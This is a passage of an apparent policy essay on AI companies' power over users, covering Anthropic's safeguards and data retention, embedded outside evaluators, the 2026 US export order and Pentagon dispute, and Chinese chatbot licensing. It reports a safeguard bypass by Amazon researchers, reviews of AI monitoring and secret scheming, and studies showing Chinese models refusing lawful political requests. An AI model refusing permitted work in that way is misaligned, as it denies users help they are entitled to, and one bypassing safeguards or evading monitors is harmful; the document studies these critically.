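Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests, but it now thought it had made the wrong choice. Flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and software that sent such a request would receive a reason for the refusal.

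The trade-off is real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic hid this safeguard and not others. The company already told users when it diverted questions about pathogens and cyberattacks, where attackers have the strongest reasons to probe the limits. It also told them when it diverted suspected distillation attempts, even though that safeguard, like the hidden one, applied to possible competitors. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is the greatest danger might still defend the secrecy, but would have to explain why Anthropic should be exempt from the restriction.

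The outcry led Anthropic to end the secrecy but not the restriction, which Willison wanted dropped entirely. There was an outcry only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy and someone had read the system card closely. Users could hardly have discovered the policy from the answers alone. If 3% of answers were poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% because of the safeguard, only about one poor answer in a hundred would be deliberate.

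### Notice, reasons and appeal

A user who is told that a weaker model answered her request can double-check the answer or put the question to another company. Being told makes competition useful to her, since she can't leave a provider over rerouting she doesn't know about.

Knowing why a request was flagged helps a user tell a mistake from a rule. If the pharmacology student learns that the filter flagged her request as toxicology, she can explain what she needs or ask her university to apply for vetted access. Reasons also let outsiders compare cases, and they might find, for example, that the filter flags the same question more often in Arabic than in English. A one-word category such as "biology" would tell the student very little, but a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to reword a request, so there is a good case for keeping the reasons brief for the most dangerous subjects.

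An appeal could get the decision on the student's question reversed. Anthropic invites users to send feedback, and it rewrote its biology rules after consulting experts inside and outside the company. Feedback may improve the filter for later users, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to reconsider her question or to tell her why it won't. Even in a formal appeal to Anthropic, the company would be judging its own decision, so the appeal would fall short of the impartial forum that republicans ask for.

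Appeals need not take much staff time. If users appealed 1% of the 100,000 diversions in the earlier example, and each appeal took ten minutes to review, reviewers would need about 170 hours in total.

Attackers can appeal too, which is the greater difficulty. If all 99 blocked attackers appealed and reviewers wrongly approved 5% of them, about five would succeed, in addition to the one the filter missed. The company could deter many attackers by requiring proof of identity, but this would also deter dissidents who need to stay anonymous. It could deter fewer dissidents by requiring identification only for appeals about the most dangerous subjects.

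### Thirty days of records

With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to require that records of all traffic to models of this class be kept for 30 days, including requests made through another company's cloud service. The new rule applied to business customers. Anthropic says that it won't use these records to train models or for anything unrelated to safety, that it logs each time a person views them, and that it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

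The records help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests. They also help it find the filter's false positives, which may benefit users who were wrongly flagged. But the company has to record everyone to get these benefits. In the earlier example, it would store 100 million requests because 100 of them were dangerous.

A law firm cannot ask Fable 5 about a client's case without Anthropic keeping a copy of its questions for a month. A hacker could steal these records, or a court could demand them. Lawyers who worry about this may leave out details that would have improved the answer, or not ask at all. Anthropic has promised limits on what its staff may do with the records, but customers cannot easily check that staff follow them.

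After customers objected, Anthropic developed an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store the records in cloud infrastructure that they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. This is a large gain in privacy for a bank or a hospital. But the system relies on customers to investigate their own employees honestly, so it works better when the problem is a rogue employee than when it is the managers. It is also a service for businesses, and a self-employed journalist with secrets as sensitive as a bank's may not have the staff or infrastructure to use it.

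### Who gets the less restricted model

Anthropic grants vetted users access by subject. Security companies could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, while the planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. A criminal who stole a biologist's account would therefore get little help with a cyberattack on a power station.

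With Fable 5.1, Anthropic described a cybersecurity programme and a life sciences programme. The cybersecurity programme initially gave members less restricted versions of weaker Claude models and was to give them access to Mythos later. The life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the American government, had enrolled its first participants.

OpenAI also offers what it calls trusted access for cyber defence, so an engineer whom Anthropic turns down may be able to apply there instead. This competition gives both companies more reason to vet people fairly and quickly.

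**Nationality.** After an American government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company restored Fable 5 to users worldwide but Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations. Mythos 5.1 was also released only to American organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit foreign ones. A hospital in Nairobi may face the same attackers as one in Boston but has to defend itself with a weaker tool. It still benefits when an American company finds and repairs a flaw in software that both hospitals use, but those repairs don't correct mistakes its own staff made in setting up the network.

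Employment affects access because an organisation can vouch for its staff. Anthropic first planned to give biology access to a small number of researchers from life science organisations. It later opened vetted access to individuals, but a freelance security researcher may find it harder to prove good intentions than an employee of a well-known company. People who get access through their job lose it if they resign, which gives their employer more power over them.

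Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. A task in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $30. Someone who ran one such task every working day would spend about $600 a month, more than many people earn. Anthropic gives some scientists free credits, but they have to qualify for those too.

### Who checks the companies

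Users can't tell whether a company's filters work as it claims, or whether it is secretly weakening their answers again. Outside evaluators could find out, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observed in January that these evaluators often had little time and limited access to models and information. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

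Access improved over the summer. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week review of the system that monitors its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

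Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company computers, office space and internal tools. Employees could talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto their reports. It could require redactions in narrow categories, but METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

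METR soon had to use that right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Much of it could be interpreted in more than one way, so outsiders can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. They at least know that most of it is missing, which they might not have known under the terms of OpenAI's summer review.

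Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Banks also can't choose their regulator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to soften criticism.

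OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire would study the inner workings of the company's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two projects.

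| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Much as colleagues do | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, or others after informing OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
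| Limits on publishing | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

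Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' descriptions of their terms support much of the criticism. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information improperly during work with outsiders. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees wary of talking to an assessor.

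Both companies invited these evaluators in and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a court's power doesn't depend on a company's consent. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

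Nearly all of this checking is for dangers that the companies have missed. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing what Anthropic has written about the risk of chemical and biological weapons. The pharmacology student, however, needs someone to count the harmless questions that the filters divert. METR can't do this from real conversations because it has no access to customers' data. That protects her privacy, but an evaluator measuring false positives would have to write test questions or find users willing to share their own.

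## Government orders to an AI company, from the Fable 5 shutdown to the Pentagon dispute

In June 2026 an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone, three days after releasing it. METR can criticise Anthropic, but it can't make the company switch off a model. The government and Anthropic had already had one serious dispute that year. In February the government tried to cut the company off from federal business because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

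### From release to restoration

The order came from the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

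The government had not demanded a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. It did so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Older Claude models kept working.

A hasty nationality check would probably have violated the order. If 150 million users were foreign and the check wrongly passed 1% of them, 1.5 million people would still have had forbidden access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees can also reach a model indirectly, through their company's internal tools or AI agents. Americans would also have had to prove their nationality, which would have ended anonymous use for everyone.

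| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Everyone | A small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 June | The export-control order arrives | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approves a list of American organisations | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | The approved organisations |
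| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Everyone | The approved organisations |

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify software flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so it had a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI chief. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export order as a reluctant last resort.

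Anthropic's own warnings about its Mythos models gave officials reason to worry about Fable 5, since only filters separated it from Mythos 5. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that if Mythos is so dangerous, Fable 5 may be too, and that Anthropic had long urged the government to take such dangers seriously. An official who believed those warnings could reasonably fear that a small gap in the filters would lead to a larger one.

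Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that nobody had shown it a way to defeat the filters across a wide range of attacks. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow weakness, hardly any could release one. In later tests, it found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the original and improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

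The evidence on this weakness favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. The government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a filter against the reported method, and did not require the company to make the model impossible to misuse.

Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, asks why a model too dangerous for people in allied countries would be safe in the hands of Americans. One possible answer is that Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so barring everyone else would exclude about 96% of dangerous users if they were spread evenly. But excluding them achieves very little if they can find the same flaws with another model.

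Brown suspects that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. The day after it arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the dispute. Two weeks later the government also held back a new OpenAI model, which suggests that officials had a real security concern, even if they also had other motives.

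### Whether an answer from a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written by export lawyers, says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

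Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Before then, people had depended on Anthropic's description because, according to Just Security, the government had released neither the order nor its reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

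American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule would fit fairly well if Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of Fable 5's weights. It fits less well if the engineer types a question into Fable 5, because the weights stay on Anthropic's machines and the engineer receives only an answer.

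The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might argue that AI models are different because users can copy a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's original code from the version a computer runs, which skilled people can sometimes do. Despite this possibility, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version a computer runs as a deemed export.

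Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. A single answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop regulated software, such as software for cyberattacks. This would support blocking such answers, but blocking the whole model would also require evidence that the filters couldn't stop those answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted existing law was enough.

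No court ruled on whether the government's letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reports. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No ruling therefore forbids a future administration from sending a similar letter.

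### What Anthropic wanted from a legal process

Officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the letter took effect at once and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic says that on the day of the order it had received only verbal evidence from the government. In practice, the company's remedy was to persuade the department that had issued the order to reverse it.

Anthropic doesn't oppose government power to block unsafe models, but it wants a statute to set out a process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". In an essay published days before the order, Amodei had called for outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic later added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

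These principles would require the government to show a company its evidence, and an independent body could then judge how serious the weakness was. Anthropic is drafting a scale for such judgements with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would consider:

- how much a weakness adds to what attackers can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to use
- how easily someone else could find it

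The flaws in the Amazon report would score low on the first test if other models could find them just as easily. But companies that sell AI models have an interest in low scores, so they shouldn't have the final say.

A full hearing would be too slow if attackers were already using a weakness to shut down hospitals. A law could let the government act immediately but make its order expire after ten days unless a judge renewed it. Under such a law, the June order would have lapsed on 22 June, eight days before the government lifted it, unless Commerce had persuaded a judge that the danger was real.

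Brown thinks it is naive to expect Congress to write neutral rules, because any power to block models will invite favouritism. That is a good argument for keeping the power narrow, but a weaker one for having no law, since the government blocked Fable 5 without a law written for that purpose.

### Early access by request

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary early access, which seemed to promise a lighter approach. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials.

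The order says that this scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Brown replies that this assurance means little if a company that skips the voluntary review can lose its model after release.

OpenAI soon faced the same problem. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get its new models at first. OpenAI had shared their names with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) points out that a list of users chosen by the government went beyond the voluntary review in the executive order. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, after the Commerce Department tested it.

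OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. A company probably won't feel free to refuse such a request two weeks after a competitor refused one and lost its best models worldwide.

Anthropic also became more cooperative. When the government lifted the controls, the company promised to give it more early access to models and their safeguards, significant compute for testing, and advance copies of reports on how people misuse Claude. These could all improve safety. But Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. A company that needs the government's goodwill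 for each release has a reason to give way on other matters, including surveillance.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon dispute had begun as a contract disagreement. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the agreed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

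In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not let Claude fight without human control, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough. It also would not allow mass surveillance, because it thought existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. A form of surveillance may be lawful only because no agency had enough staff to do it to everyone when legislators wrote the rules.

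On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the second threat is hard to reconcile with the first.

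Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that military contractors couldn't use Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Agencies began removing Claude within days, and more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

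The Pentagon had a serious democratic argument, which was that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but have no say in choosing Amodei. Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations.

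This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic's other customers. Lawfare similarly accepts that the government had reason to worry about Anthropic's reliability but argues that Trump and Hegseth went beyond what the law allowed.

### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures under one law. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation under the other. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the appeals judges weighed Anthropic's financial losses against judicial interference with military technology during a war.

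Their final rulings also differed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the appeals court's reasoning.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that source might do | Sabotage, or otherwise "subvert", a system | Sabotage, or otherwise "manipulate", a system |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
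| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, because the government needed to act quickly |
| Result | The designation and wider bans were unlawful | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

The judges disagreed partly because of the wording of the laws and partly because they interpreted the same events differently. Lin noted that Anthropic had held a high security clearance while its restrictions were in force, and that the Pentagon raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. In its memorandum, the Pentagon complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press. The appeals judges attributed the decision to the contract, since the government had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years.

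Lin and the appeals court also focused on different technical dangers. Lin found that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The appeals court was more concerned about training. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought Anthropic could build its restrictions into a model, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

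Both concerns fit the facts. A company that can't access a running model can still decide how the next one will behave. The Pentagon tests each new model but could miss a rare refusal. If a model refused in one situation out of 10,000, 1,000 independent tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Any supplier's model could have such a fault, though, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other companies'.

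Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling, warning that a contractor who enforced lawful restrictions in good faith would have to accept the government's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary software companies, because many of them can change a product through updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

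On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott. The government was expected to appeal against her decision (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

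### How the same power can protect people or expose them

A company that can refuse a government may protect people who are not involved in the dispute. For example, an agency that wants to monitor every American with AI needs a supplier, and each supplier that refuses makes the monitoring harder.

One company's refusal may not stop the government. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other companies had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If four companies could do the work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be only about 6%. If one company had a monopoly, the chance of refusal would be 50%, but the government would have only one company to threaten or win over.

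Anthropic's refusal also showed Americans that the Pentagon wanted a contract without a specific ban on mass surveillance, and they could question their representatives about it. Lin's ruling protects this kind of refusal in particular, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for making the dispute public. If companies expect such punishment, they are more likely to give in privately, and voters may never find out what the companies agreed to.

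In June the government benefited from Anthropic's control over its users. It sent the company one letter, and the company complied within hours, so the government didn't have to find hundreds of millions of people or seize their computers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how AI companies are becoming gatekeepers that must watch their users and enforce unclear government policies.

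The Pentagon used Claude on systems that Anthropic could not switch off, and Anthropic could not read its requests. Fable 5's users had neither protection, which left the public less protected from the US government than the Pentagon was from Anthropic. Users could turn to another company's model, but there were so few leading American developers that the government could have cut foreign users off from all of them with a handful of letters.

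Taking away a company's power to cut off users would protect users from such orders, but the company could then do nothing about a user who was planning an attack. A society that wants intermediaries to stop catastrophic misuse has to accept that someone will also be able to order them to block other uses, so the legal limits on those orders matter as much as the accuracy of the filters.

### People and governments abroad

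Most of the world's people had no vote in electing the government that issued the June order. Americans who objected could complain to a member of Congress or vote for someone else, but people in other countries could only hope that their own officials would raise the matter in Washington. The order did not exempt close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order, as worded, barred the institute's British staff from the model.

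The partial restoration on 26 June made access depend on a person's employer. Reddie quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which allowed approved American organisations to give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5 too. A French engineer at an approved company could therefore use it before the French government could. The rule makes some sense for security, because the company can supervise its engineer, but it also lets American employers offer access that foreign employers can't.

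Foreign companies had reason to worry even though the shutdown was short. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. The order didn't cover older Claude models, but the company can't know whether the next order will. If the company builds its work around Claude, an official in Washington could disrupt that work without dealing with the company or the Indian government.

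When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, users abroad regained nearly all the freedom they had lost, if freedom means non-interference. On the republican view of freedom, their position had hardly improved, because the government could still cut them off and they had gained no right to notice, reasons or appeal.

Open-weight models limit this power. If the best open model is about three months behind the best closed ones, as Raschka estimates, a country that loses access to American models falls back by roughly three months, plus the time it takes to switch. For cyber defence, the loss would be closer to six months. Such a setback would be serious for a bank under attack but tolerable for most schools and offices. The threat would be much greater if open developers stopped publishing or fell further behind.

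A foreign government could also ask for a copy of a leading model on machines that the developer can't switch off, as the Pentagon had. Washington might block the delivery, since export law applies more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers. But once the copy had arrived, a letter to Anthropic would no longer be enough to disable it. Anthropic would have to trust that government to protect the weights from theft, and the country's own citizens would need some protection from a government with a powerful model that no outsider could turn off.

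## China's licensed AI providers, many companies under one rulebook

More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). They can choose among hundreds of competing services, but every company that offers one to the public must filter it according to the state's rules.

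The Chinese rules restrict what every company's models may produce, whereas the American order of June 2026 restricted who could use one company's models. China's case therefore tests whether competition among intermediaries still protects users when one authority gives orders to all of them.

### How a company gets permission to offer a chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company uses only for its own research. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity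 and social stability.

Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes general chatbots. A company that wants to launch one goes through these steps:

1. It screens its training data and tests the model's answers.
2. It completes a security assessment and files its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), through the regulator's local office.
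3. Once the CAC has accepted the filing, it can launch the service, and it must display the model's name and filing number.
4. It keeps monitoring what users ask and what the model answers.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office. Pan and Xu describe filing as government approval before release. The CAC also audits companies afterwards, and can fine them or shut them down.

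By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). One company can file several services, so the number of competing companies is lower than these totals.

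Foreign companies must follow the same procedure. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to offer its AI service on tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### The keyword lists and the pass marks

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these duties. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, separatism, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

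| What the company prepares or tests | Required size or result |
|---|---|
| List of forbidden keywords | At least 10,000, updated every week |
| Questions for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, updated every month |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, of which it refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, of which it refuses no more than 5% |

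Most of these figures are in an appendix of reference methods, and the standard is formally a recommendation. CSET's editors doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while companies are competing fiercely. But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to meet it.

The government leaves much of the detail to the companies. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination, which accounts for 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords. The company can divide the other 7,500 among those risks as it likes. It also writes its own test questions, so two companies could set different limits on what their models may say and both pass. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry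 of Public Security.

The limit on refusals gives users some protection. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by blocking every political question. But the answers must also avoid harming the national image. The safest way to meet both requirements is to follow the government's position, which may mislead users more than a refusal would.

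### What researchers found when they asked

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They chose subjects that the government had censored on social media or Wikipedia, or that Human Rights Watch had covered. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused 0% to 2.8%.

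Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

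The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect, but it also had academic origins. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

In a second experiment, reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities such as petitions. They kept the request the same and changed only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

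| Developers | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one, it refused and suggested official channels instead.

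The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help mobilising others, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the user wanted to mobilise people in support of the government, they refused 54% of the time. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together.

The models went further than those censors, however, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking anyone to act. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify such requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as not calling for action.

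A company's incentives may explain this excess caution. Suppose that answering a question earns a company one yuan, and that giving a forbidden answer costs it 100,000 yuan in fines and lost business. It should refuse any question with more than a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a forbidden answer. Competition makes needless refusals more costly, because annoyed users may leave. But even if each refusal lost the company ten yuan in future business, it should still refuse whenever the chance exceeded about one in 9,000.

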